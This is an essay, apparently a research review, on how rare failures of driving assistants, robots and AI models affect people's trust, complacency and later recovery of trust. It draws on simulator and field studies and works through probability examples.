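People may ask an AI model for a recipe, a legal summary and a line of code within the same hour, so the range of situations matters at least as much for them as for drivers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 to January 2025 about AI answers that sound plausible but are false. Of the 187 participants who used AI models, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

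These figures poorly measure the effect of getting a false answer. Only 68% of the users were sure they had gotten one, and another 14% didn't know. Some lost trust during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example. One said the example made them doubt every answer AI had ever given them. For that person, a single event changed trust across every type of task at once, rather than situation by situation.

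Other participants trusted ChatGPT more for some tasks than for others. One trusted it completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on it for everyday questions and purchases, but never for important questions in unfamiliar fields. Of the users, 51% checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% never did. Ryser and colleagues interpret this as people calibrating their trust to the context.

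However, how much a mistake matters is different from how likely it is. If someone asks a model for the date of a battle, the answer is no more likely to be wrong because she needs it for an essay. It is sensible to check more carefully in that case, but doing so shows that her reliance depends on the stakes, not that she has learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong. Some participants also gave inconsistent accounts, since they said they checked everything but accepted the model's summaries without question.

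### What makes two situations different?

The main objection to this view is that nobody has settled what counts as a different situation. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which acknowledges this problem, suggests defining a situation as a configuration of elements in the environment within some volume of time and space. For a car, its sensors' range and update rate could set that volume. For drivers, there is no agreement on when a situation begins or ends, what makes it unique, or when two situations are similar, and people probably set these boundaries differently.

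The view's predictions depend on how finely situations are classified, because the same driver can count as an expert under one list of types and a beginner under another. Suppose a researcher sorts trips by three kinds of road, four kinds of weather, day or night, three levels of traffic, and whether there are roadworks. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 types of situation. If a driver has made 1,000 trips without a failure, spread evenly among these types, she has about seven in each, and the upper bound on the failure rate for any one type is about 35%. If the researcher instead treats all driving as one type, the same trips give an upper bound of 0.3%.

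A flexible list of situations also makes the view hard to refute. If a user's trust changes sharply on an apparently ordinary trip, a defender of the view can always find something new about the trip, such as low sun on a wet road. To test the view, researchers would have to settle the list before they looked at anyone's trust.

One solution is to count two situations as the same type if the system is equally reliable in both. This is the right standard for judging whether trust is well placed, and it makes the list of types a matter of fact. But users can't see that list, and engineers may discover parts of it only when something goes wrong. The commuter doesn't know whether her assistant failed because of the roadworks or because of the old lane marking, which she might also meet on a newly resurfaced road without roadworks. A software update could change the list overnight.

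The alternative is to count situations as the same if the user expects the system to perform equally well in them. This should predict her trust better, but it is little help in judging whether her expectations are correct. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such judgements about AI. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

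For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Wrong answers affected more of their other expectations than right answers did, with average chances of revision of 46% and 32% according to a statistical model the researchers trained on the judgements. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. Seeing an AI name a colour correctly did little to raise people's expectations of its chemistry answers, but seeing it get the colour wrong was more likely to lower them.

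People often grouped situations in ways that did not match the AI's abilities. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which position each player held in a football match as they swapped places, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. People who had seen the first answer treated the two problems as the same type of situation and became more confident that the model would get the second right.

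Vafa and colleagues also compared eight AI models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best for a user who would rely on an answer she thought more than 50% likely to be right. It matched worst, by a small margin, for a user who insisted on 99%, because people who had seen it do well became too confident about what else it could do. These models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed.

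Such mismatches also explain why a rare failure can matter more than its frequency alone would imply. Before the failure, the commuter probably thought of roadworks as ordinary motorway, which her hundred good trips seemed to cover. The failure gave her a reason to treat roadworks as a separate type of situation, in which she had almost no experience.

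## The view that rare failures count for too little

The commuter is unusual because she has seen her car's driving assistant fail. Most owners of the same car have not, and according to this view they drive as if the assistant will never fail. If so, rare failures have too little effect on how people use a system, even if each one strongly affects the person who experiences it.

### Odds that people read and odds that people experience

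Psychologists distinguish between decisions based on a description of a risk and decisions based on experience of it. A parent may read that a vaccine causes seizures in one child in 14,000, while a doctor may have vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether the two kinds of information lead to different choices.

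They gave 100 students pairs of gambles to choose between. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. These students could press as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

One of the pairs resembles the choice between driving by hand, which takes a little effort every time, and using an assistant that seldom fails but fails badly. Students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure loss. Only 36% of the students who had read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across all six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if rare events carry less weight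 in decisions from experience.

Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per pair, or about seven times per button. In a sample that small, a rare outcome is more likely to appear too rarely than too often, and 78% of students saw it less often than its true odds implied. This affected their choices. All 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than expected chose the gamble that carried it, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

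Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events seldom appear among the last few outcomes, so someone who relies mainly on recent ones will neglect rare events even after a lot of experience.

### Bad luck in the sample or bad weighting

Hertwig and colleagues called for a separate theory of decisions from experience. Prospect theory, the leading theory of risky choice, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight, but these students seemed to give them too little.

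Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the students had mostly weighed the evidence normally but had seen unrepresentative samples. When they reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had observed, most choices fitted prospect theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The median correlation between a student's estimates and the frequencies that student had seen was 0.97.

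If Fox and Hadar are right, a driver who has never seen her car fail is accurately remembering a record that by luck contains no failures, rather than ignoring failures. Their theory also implies that a driver who has seen a failure will give it extra weight. However, estimates in their experiment were off by about 6 percentage points on average. That error is small for gambles with odds between 2.5% and 100%, but too large to show much about whether people can tell a failure rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 1,000.

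Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience, but some of it remained when there was almost no sampling error. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, still considered the gap's causes and exact nature unclear.

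The gap also depends on the kind of choice. According to *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, the abstract of a talk at the Technion in September 2026, it reliably appears when people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, but can vanish or reverse when both options are risky. Driving by hand is also risky, so drivers may not neglect rare failures as students did in button-pressing experiments. The rare events in those experiments also had probabilities of up to 20%, which would be an unacceptable failure rate for a car.

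### One failure in 1,000 uses

The sampling argument doesn't depend on the details of these experiments. Suppose an assistant fails once in 1,000 uses, independently each time, and many owners have each used it 200 times. The chance that an owner has seen no failure is

0.999^200 = 0.819

and the chance that she has seen exactly one is

200 × 0.001 × 0.999^199 = 0.164

| Failures in 200 uses | Share of owners | Failure rate in the owner's own record |
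|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | Zero |
| One | 16.4% | 1 in 200, five times too high |
| Two or more | 1.7% | At least 1 in 100, ten or more times too high |

The average of all these records is exactly 1 in 1,000, yet no owner's record shows that rate. If every owner believes her own record, about four in five will think the car never fails, and the rest will think it fails at least five times as often as it does. Neglect and overreaction both come from trusting one's own experience, and neither requires a bias for or against failures.

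This helps reconcile the fifth view with the experiments in which a failure lowered trust sharply. Researchers who study failures usually arrange for their participants to experience one, so they learn how the unlucky fifth of owners would react. If they followed 30 owners through 200 ordinary uses each, only five or six would experience a failure. A Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* may be one of these unlucky owners. The car braked hard for no apparent reason on an Interstate, in the middle of the day and in perfect weather, slowing from 80 miles an hour to about 40. The driver didn't use the system for the next month or so.

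Owners learn about rare failures only slowly through longer use. Half of them have seen a failure after 693 uses, and 37% still haven't after 1,000. If people also forget, longer use may not help at all. An owner who judges the car by her last 20 uses has only a 2% chance of a failure among them, however many years she has owned it.

The argument has a gap, though, because people needn't treat a clean record as proof of perfection. An owner who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 200 clean uses, estimate the rate at 1 in 202. That is about five times the true rate, so the owner would be too cautious. Most of the evidence on whether real users treat a clean record as a guarantee comes from observing their behaviour.

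### Complacency in the cockpit

Aviation researchers worried about this long before cars could steer themselves. In August 1987, an airliner crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) recounts that the crew had not used the checklist for confirming that the wing flaps and slats were extended. An automatic system should have warned them, but it wasn't working. Prinzel blames the accident partly on complacency, which Earl Wiener had defined in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion".

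Researchers found it harder than expected to produce complacency in a laboratory. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with an aid that failed twice in two hours. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues thought the task had been too easy to monitor because participants, unlike pilots, didn't have several jobs to do at once.

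Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people three tasks in a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a marker on target by hand, managed the fuel, and were supposed to catch any malfunctions missed by the automation monitoring the system gauges. According to Prinzel, the automation detected a constant 56.25% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 87.5% for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

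After about 20 minutes, participants using automation of constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its misses than those using automation of variable reliability. When the researchers removed the other two tasks, people caught the misses very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman replicated the main result in 1997 and found that moving the gauges to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem.

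The experiment is the classic evidence for complacency, but it fits the fifth view less well than its reputation suggests. At the lower constant level, the automation missed seven of every 16 malfunctions, so failures were common. Yet Prinzel reports that people monitored equally poorly at both constant levels. The variable automation caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, a rate between the two constant levels. If people checked according to reliability, the participants using it should have monitored better than one constant group and worse than the other, but they monitored best.

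Consistency seems to have dulled attention more than reliability did. It's also possible that people at the lower level of reliability never realised how bad their automation was. Someone busy with the fuel who has stopped looking at the gauges doesn't see the misses, so the failures seem rare to her.

### A month with a new car

Two field studies followed drivers as they got used to partial, or Level 2, automation.

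Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. The car reminds an inattentive driver to pay attention, escalates if she doesn't respond, and finally slows down and locks her out of Autopilot. As the weeks passed, drivers looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities, and set off more first reminders. They also responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month. The drivers had 16 lockouts in total, and lockouts became less frequent over time.

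In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system, with groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers. They recorded how often drivers handled something distracting or had both hands off the wheel. Two groups were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did them often from the start, which Reagan and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that those drivers may have spent more time on roads where the system works well.

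The fifth view predicts these changes, and they happened on real roads without staged failures. The Tesla drivers also learned fastest about the consequences they met most often. A driver gets a reminder within moments of looking away, so she soon learns how long she can look away before one comes. She almost never crashes, so she learns very little from experience about how likely a crash is.

However, both studies used small groups, and neither shows that drivers had come to believe the car wouldn't fail. A driver may look at her phone more in the fourth week because she has learned when the car will tolerate it, or because the novelty of watching the car steer has worn off. She may also have seen the car make mistakes and learned on which roads she can safely glance at her phone, in which case some of the change would be good calibration.

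### Crashing with eyes on the road

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 76 people on a test track near Gothenburg. Each supervised a seemingly very reliable driving assistant in a Volvo for 30 minutes, while a safety driver in the back seat actually controlled the car. The Volvo followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without incident. Then the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car about three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver.

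Twenty-one people, or 28%, hit the obstacle. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the system had limits, including objects in the lane, and that drivers should step in when necessary. Drivers who looked away too much also got reminders during the drive. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), the first report on these experiments, notes that the reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but that drivers still crashed while looking straight at the object.

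A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the steering wheel during the emergency, and nearly half never steered. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made little difference. Of the 30 who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. Afterwards, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act.

This is hard to explain as simple ignorance, since the drivers had been given a correct description. Half an hour of smooth driving apparently influenced them more than the briefing did. Similarly, drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' road study lost track of system limits they had read about but never encountered.

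The link between trust and the crashes is uncertain. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. But drivers gave these ratings after the event, and a driver who had just watched her car hit a rubbish bag may well have concluded that she must have trusted it. Another 25 drivers reported high trust and didn't crash, so trust was at most part of the cause. The experiment also can't show that the car's clean record caused the crashes, because all 76 drivers had the same half-hour of reliable driving. There was no comparison group who met the obstacle in the first minute, or after a few visible mistakes. Some drivers may already have believed before the experiment that a modern Volvo would stop for obstacles.

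A warning seems to solve the immediate problem. Pipkorn (2022) reports in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* that nobody crashed when a car issued a takeover request before the same event. The warning was not the only difference, because that car also drove itself and required nothing of the driver until the request. Still, the comparison suggests that drivers can avoid the obstacle once they know that it's their job, which they have three seconds to work out when the system fails without warning.

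### Failures that nobody notices

The sampling example assumed that an owner sees every failure. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a failure that was easy to miss with an obvious one. Thirty-seven people each completed three motorway drives in a simulated self-driving car while doing a word search on paper. On one drive, the turn signals failed to come on when the car overtook. On another, a ransomware message filled the touchscreen, addressing the participant by name and demanding £200 in Bitcoin. Nothing went wrong on the third. The car drove equally well on all three drives and never asked anyone to take over.

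Six people took over after the turn signals failed, but only one of them said afterwards that they had noticed the missing signals, so the other five must have had some other reason. Nine took over after the ransomware appeared, which was not significantly more. The clearest difference was in the word search, which 32 people resumed after the signals failed and only 24 after the ransomware appeared.

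Payre and colleagues treat going back to the puzzle as a sign of trust, and conclude that the ransomware damaged trust more. Their questionnaires support this less clearly, because average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three drives. People may have left the puzzle alone because they were dealing with an alarming message on the screen. Ransomware is also strange to compare with a broken indicator, since it reflects the car's security more than its driving.

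Changing lanes without signalling is dangerous, but almost nobody knew the car had done it, even among the people who took control. An error they didn't see can't have lowered their trust in the software.

Unnoticed failures make the neglect in the sampling example worse. If owners notice only one failure in four, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses appears to fail once in 4,000, and the share of owners who have seen no failure after 200 uses rises from 82% to 95%. Those owners then watch less closely and notice even fewer failures. This effect is limited because owners will notice a crash even when they aren't watching closely, though they are most likely to miss the small errors that might have warned them.

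### When checking less is sensible

People who check less are not necessarily making a mistake, because a reliable system warrants less checking. They are complacent only if they check less than the system's reliability warrants. Checking also takes time and attention that they could spend on something else.

Let p be the chance that the system is wrong, k the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

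p × k × L > c

Suppose an AI model makes a serious error in one answer in 1,000, and a one-minute check always finds it. Two users have each received 200 answers. One has seen no errors and believes the model makes none, while the other has seen one and believes the rate is 1 in 200.

| Time lost to an uncaught error | True average saving per check | User who has seen no errors | User who has seen one error |
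|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.12 minutes | Skips the check, rightly | Skips the check, rightly |
| 10 hours | 0.6 minutes | Skips the check, rightly | Checks, and wastes time |
| 50 hours | 3 minutes | Skips the check, wrongly | Checks, rightly |

Both users are wrong about the model, but their mistakes matter only at certain stakes. The user who thinks it never errs does the right thing in two of the three rows, and her overtrust does her no harm on most everyday questions. Too much checking also does harm, as when the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's drone task tracked less well.

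Some of the poor monitoring in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment may have been sensible in this way, because participants also had to track a marker and manage fuel. That can't be the whole explanation, since participants didn't pay much more attention to the automation that missed seven of 16 malfunctions than to the one that missed two, even though its higher failure rate warranted it.

Occasional spot checks work badly against rare errors. A user who checks every tenth answer from this model will find a serious error about once in 10,000 answers. She'll probably stop checking long before then, because finding no serious errors will look like strong evidence that checking is pointless.

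The calculation has a different result for a driver. Watching the road is somewhat boring, but a failure she doesn't catch could kill her or someone else. The cyclist in the next lane shares that risk and gains nothing when she looks at her phone, so the level of attention that seems worthwhile to her may still be too low. The value of watching also depends on k. The drivers in Gothenburg who crashed were looking at the obstacle, and watching the road would have been worth much more to them if they had also expected to have to brake.

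## How long a loss of trust lasts and whether its timing matters

The commuter trusts her assistant less after the roadworks, but her trust may recover within a week. Walker and colleagues suspected that rare situations have a particularly lasting effect on trust. Several experiments have tracked trust after a failure, but mostly for minutes rather than months.

Recovery can mean that trust returns to its level just before the failure, or that it catches up with the trust of people who never saw one. Catching up is harder, because trust usually grows during trouble-free use. A driver who uses the simple count of successes and failures estimates the car's reliability at 80% after three good drives. A failure on the fourth drive lowers her estimate to 67%, and three more good drives raise it to 78%. One more good drive brings it back to 80%, but a driver who had no failures over the same eight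 drives is then at 90%.

In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, most of the lost trust returns after one good trial. How long a loss of trust lasts is therefore a clue to how far back people remember a system's performance.

### Two swerves in fifteen minutes

After their low-risk and high-risk drives, the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator took a third drive, in which the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane. Half of them experienced the swerves early, at 4.3 and 9.4 km, and the other half late, at 21.6 and 26.7 km. An experimenter asked them at several points, including 10 and 90 seconds after each failure, how much they trusted the system "at the moment".

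Among the drivers who experienced early failures, trust fell immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended and kept rising over the next two ratings. Ebinger and colleagues describe the recovery as full, so the two alarming failures stopped affecting trust within minutes.

Trust recovered to its earlier level. Nobody took the third drive without a failure, so the experiment can't show whether trust reached the level it would have had if the car had never failed. The analysis of recovery also covers only the 20 drivers whose car failed early.

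The drivers' trust probably should not have recovered so completely. The car swerved twice in 33 km, or once every 16.5 km on average. If it kept failing at random at that rate, it would still have a 24% chance of covering the last 23.6 km without a swerve, so the drivers had only weak evidence that the problem had gone away. They may have assumed that the fault was temporary, but nobody had told them so.

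### Knowing in advance what might go wrong

Two simulator experiments at Ulm University did include people who never experienced a malfunction during the main drive. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car overtook other vehicles on a motorway, and rated their trust after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive. It signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder.

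Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 on a seven-point scale, but rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the last manoeuvre it was 5.99, not significantly different from the 5.72 in the group without a malfunction. Trust had therefore recovered in both senses. However, the malfunction was mild, since the car announced it and stopped safely, whereas the commuter's assistant steered at a barrier without warning.

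The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether preparation could prevent the fall in trust. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also practised the emergency stop. When the malfunction came, their trust barely fell, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among participants without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then rose to 5.55 after the next manoeuvre and 5.75 after the following one.

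The researchers found a significant dip and recovery in trust in the unprepared group but not in the prepared group. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups, which had only 11 and 12 people. The explanation probably mattered more than the practice, because everyone in the first experiment had also practised the emergency stop, without being told why, and their trust still fell.

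Some losses in these experiments lasted longer. Near the end of the first experiment, the car issued its second takeover request, and trust in the group without a malfunction fell from 5.72 to 5.12. It was 5.02 at the final rating, after the car had resumed driving, so we don't know whether it would have recovered later.

After the second experiment, participants gave an overall trust rating. The people who had met the malfunction unprepared gave an average of 5.45, half a point below their last rating during the drive. In the other three groups, the overall rating was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. The unprepared group had eleven people, so its larger drop could easily be chance. But people may also stop worrying about a failure during the drive and still count it against the car when they look back.

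### A loss that lasted three more drives

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, found a longer-lasting loss. In this experiment, 122 students took seven simulated drives in one session and filled in a trust questionnaire after each. On the fourth drive, the car encountered construction work in its lane. In one group, the car avoided it. In the second, the car issued a takeover request about six seconds before reaching it. In the third, the car did not react, and only 38% of the students avoided a crash, compared with 98% of those who got the request.

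Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, students who had experienced the request or the failure trusted the car less than those whose car had handled the situation. Trust among the students who had experienced either event then rose slowly and levelled off over the last two drives, but it did not regain its earlier level and stayed below that of the group with no errors.

The takeover request lowered trust about as much as the failure did, although nearly everyone who received a request avoided the hazard. The difference in trust was not significant, but a follow-up test could not establish that the two effects were equal. Nobody told the students why the car had issued the request, and Mishler suggests that some may have taken it for a malfunction.

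The crashes may have made the loss more lasting, but they can't explain why it lasted among students who got the request. A more likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers about their trust at that moment, while Mishler told students to rate the system across all their drives. Three drives after the failure, a fair rating of the whole record should still take it into account. By the simple count, trust would also still be slightly below its earlier level at that point, so the students may have been reporting the record accurately rather than giving the failure too much weight.

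### Betting on a robot that has failed

People's choices can also show how far their trust has recovered after a failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people three videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

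The first video showed a failure, a failure followed at once by a success, or a success alone. The other two videos always showed successes. The average score fell by 3.4 points when the robot failed to grip the bottle and by 2.5 when it froze. After all three videos, every group scored higher than before the first. In a final choice with no money at stake, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

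However, people whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower on average than everyone else, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. Some difference was reasonable, because they had seen the robot succeed in only two of the three videos, while the others had seen it succeed in all three. The true gap may be larger, because 4.58 is already close to the maximum score.

The failure had no detectable effect on scores when the robot succeeded later in the same video. Participants who saw both raised their scores about as much as those who had seen only a success. They may have judged the attempt by how it ended and treated the earlier slip or pause as part of getting the job done.

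### Why early and late failures have both looked worse

If trust recovers after a failure, researchers get different results depending on when they measure it, which probably explains much of the disagreement about whether early or late failures do more harm. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot in difficult scenarios and made its autonomous mode unreliable at different points. According to Ebinger and colleagues, the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire after the interaction and found that late failures lowered it more. They attributed this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight.

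In 2013, several of the same researchers asked people to report changes in their trust while operating the robot. When the researchers added up these reports, early failures appeared to do more damage. They concluded that questionnaires at the end of a run had masked the trust lost after early failures.

Ebinger and colleagues object that the sum was also biased. The researchers recorded the whole period of low trust after an early failure, but only part of it after a late one, because the run ended before people had finished recovering.

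Both results could arise without any real effect of timing. Suppose someone rates her trust ten times during a run. Her rating starts at 6, falls to 3 after a failure, then rises by one point per rating until it is back at 6.

| | Failure just before the second rating | Failure just before the tenth rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 |
| Fall after the failure | 3 | 3 |
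| Average rating | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Last rating | 6 | 3 |

If a person reacts in exactly the same way to an early failure in one run and a late failure in another, the apparent effect of timing can depend on how trust is measured. A researcher who averages her trust over each run will conclude that early failures are worse, and one who asks about it only at the end will conclude that late failures are worse.

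In their own experiment, Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the last rating before the failure with the first one after it. They measured the drop as a percentage because trust grows during a drive and so has further to fall later. Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.63).

With about 20 drivers in each group, this result rules out only large effects. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure than after an early one to a loss 19 points larger. A late failure is therefore unlikely to cause twice the loss, but the loss could be half as large again or a third smaller. The experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 22 points or more. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would have required more than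 90 drivers in each group.

Theory is also inconclusive about timing. Ebinger and colleagues predicted that early failures would damage trust more, because a new driver's mental model of the system is too poor to explain them. In discussing their results, they also suggest that late failures could do more damage, because the driver has to rebuild an established model.

The experiment also does not show whether trust takes longer to recover from a late failure. The drive ended about three minutes after the second late swerve, so the researchers had less time to track recovery than after the early swerves.

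### One serious mistake at the end

The same difficulty affects *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), in which Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI raised one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale.

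Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, a serious final error led to significantly lower trust than either no error or a minor error at any point. In the social media setting, none of the reported differences between conditions was significant.

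These results are better evidence about severity than about timing. Isolating timing requires comparing a serious error at the end with an equally serious one at the start, and the researchers do not list that comparison among their significant ones. Across both settings and both levels of severity, average trust was slightly higher after an early error (3.11) than after a late one (3.01).

Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of late errors partly to recency bias, in which people give too much weight to whatever came last, and partly to the lack of later successes to repair trust. Recency bias would distort people's judgement, but if people just need time to regain trust, the low rating may be only temporary. A single rating at the end isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, as the researchers warn, a developer could make an AI system seem more trustworthy by arranging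 its outputs to finish on a success.

### A bad start

Early failures could still do more lasting harm if they put people off a system before it can improve. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this with an AI that appeared to identify insects and other arthropods. Their analysis covered 111 people, who all saw the same 40 pictures. The AI got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some people saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the errors first. Everyone rated their trust after every five pictures.

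The timing of the AI's errors affected trust only among experts, meaning people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year. Experts who saw the errors first trusted the AI less on average. Novices trusted it throughout, probably because they seldom knew when it was wrong.

The lower average trust among people who saw the errors first is weak evidence of a lasting first impression, because experts who based each rating on the AI's accuracy so far would also have trusted it less on average. When participants rated their trust, that accuracy averaged 80% for people who saw the correct answers first and 17% for those who saw the errors first. It reached 47.5% for both groups only at the end.

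Experts who saw the correct answers first lost a lot of trust, but those who saw the errors first regained very little. The running percentage of correct answers changed by similar amounts in the two orders, falling from 100% to 47.5% in one and rising from zero to 47.5% in the other. Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, 11 said they distrusted the AI regardless of any change, and only 8 said their trust had risen slightly. One noticed the improvement but had already found the mistakes "too scandalous".

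At the end, experts' estimates of the AI's accuracy still depended on the order of the pictures, even though everyone had seen the same ones. A trust questionnaire was less clear, showing no significant effect of order (p = 0.055). On balance, the experiment suggests that early errors can have a lasting effect on how people judge a system if they recognise those errors. But 21 errors in a row are very different from one rare failure. They give an expert good reason to think the system is useless, while a commuter whose car fails on its second trip has much less evidence.

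### When ratings, monitoring and use recover at different speeds

Drivers' reported trust in a car may not match how closely they monitor it. Ebinger and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to measure monitoring, with usable data from 19 of the drivers whose car failed early. These drivers watched the road more when the car swerved, then returned to their videos about as quickly as they had looked up, but their trust took longer to recover. This order is worse for safety than the reverse, because drivers stopped watching the car before they fully trusted it.

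By contrast, students in Manzey and colleagues' space capsule study who experienced an early failure kept doing extra checks after their trust had recovered. The two tasks differ in many ways. One is that the drivers could watch YouTube instead of the road, whereas checking diagnoses was part of the students' work.

People's use of a system can also change differently from their trust in it. In Desai and colleagues' first experiment, drops in reliability changed how often and when people switched the robot's autonomous mode on or off. In the 2013 experiment, feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust.

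Whether people return to a system also depends on the alternative. If people rely on a system when they expect it to do better than they would, the participants in Violette and colleagues' experiment should have gone back to the robot as soon as they thought it more than 50% likely to succeed, because the alternative was a coin toss. A driver's alternative is her own driving, which she probably considers far more reliable than a coin toss, so she could regain as much trust as the participants did and still leave the driving assistant off.

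### People who stop using the system

Nearly all this evidence comes from experiments that kept showing people the system working. Participants who bet on the coin still watched the robot succeed, and Mishler's students went on to the next drive whether or not they had crashed. An owner who switches her assistant off no longer sees it work, so her trust may stay low however much time passes.

Most of the experiments also involved only one or two failures. Tabatabaei and colleagues point out that researchers have studied single robot failures widely, but in ordinary use a second failure may come before trust has recovered from the first. Some users may then give up on the robot, even if they would have forgiven either failure on its own.

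Stepping in too soon can have a similar effect within a single task. Violette and colleagues give the example of someone who stops the robot when it picks up a stapler instead of the bottle. She sees only a failure, though the robot might have gone on to finish the job. A driver who takes the wheel at every wobble never finds out which wobbles the car would have corrected. Taking the wheel may still be right, because waiting to find out could be dangerous.

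Studies that survey only current users can also overstate recovery, because they leave out people who stopped using the system. Suppose 100 owners rate their trust in their car's driving assistant at 90 out of 100 before each experiences a failure. Afterwards, trust falls to 70 among 70 owners, who keep using the assistant, and to 40 among the other 30, who switch it off for good. A month later, the first group is back at 90 and the second is still at 40. A survey of current users would show a full recovery, but the average across all 100 owners would be 75.

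## Whether a few chosen experiences can replace long exposure

A driving simulator could show a car owner in one afternoon rare failures that might take her years to encounter on the road. Suppose a driving assistant can fail in three ways, each of which happens once in 3,000 uses. On average, she would need 1,000 uses to see one kind of failure, another 1,500 to see a second, and another 3,000 to see the last. The total is 5,500 uses, or about seven and a half years at two uses a day.

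A few chosen experiences can replace long exposure only if people learn mainly from what happens while they use a system, rather than from how long they use it. The most direct test is to give two groups the same amount of time with a system and vary what happens during that time.

### Five commutes with and without system limits

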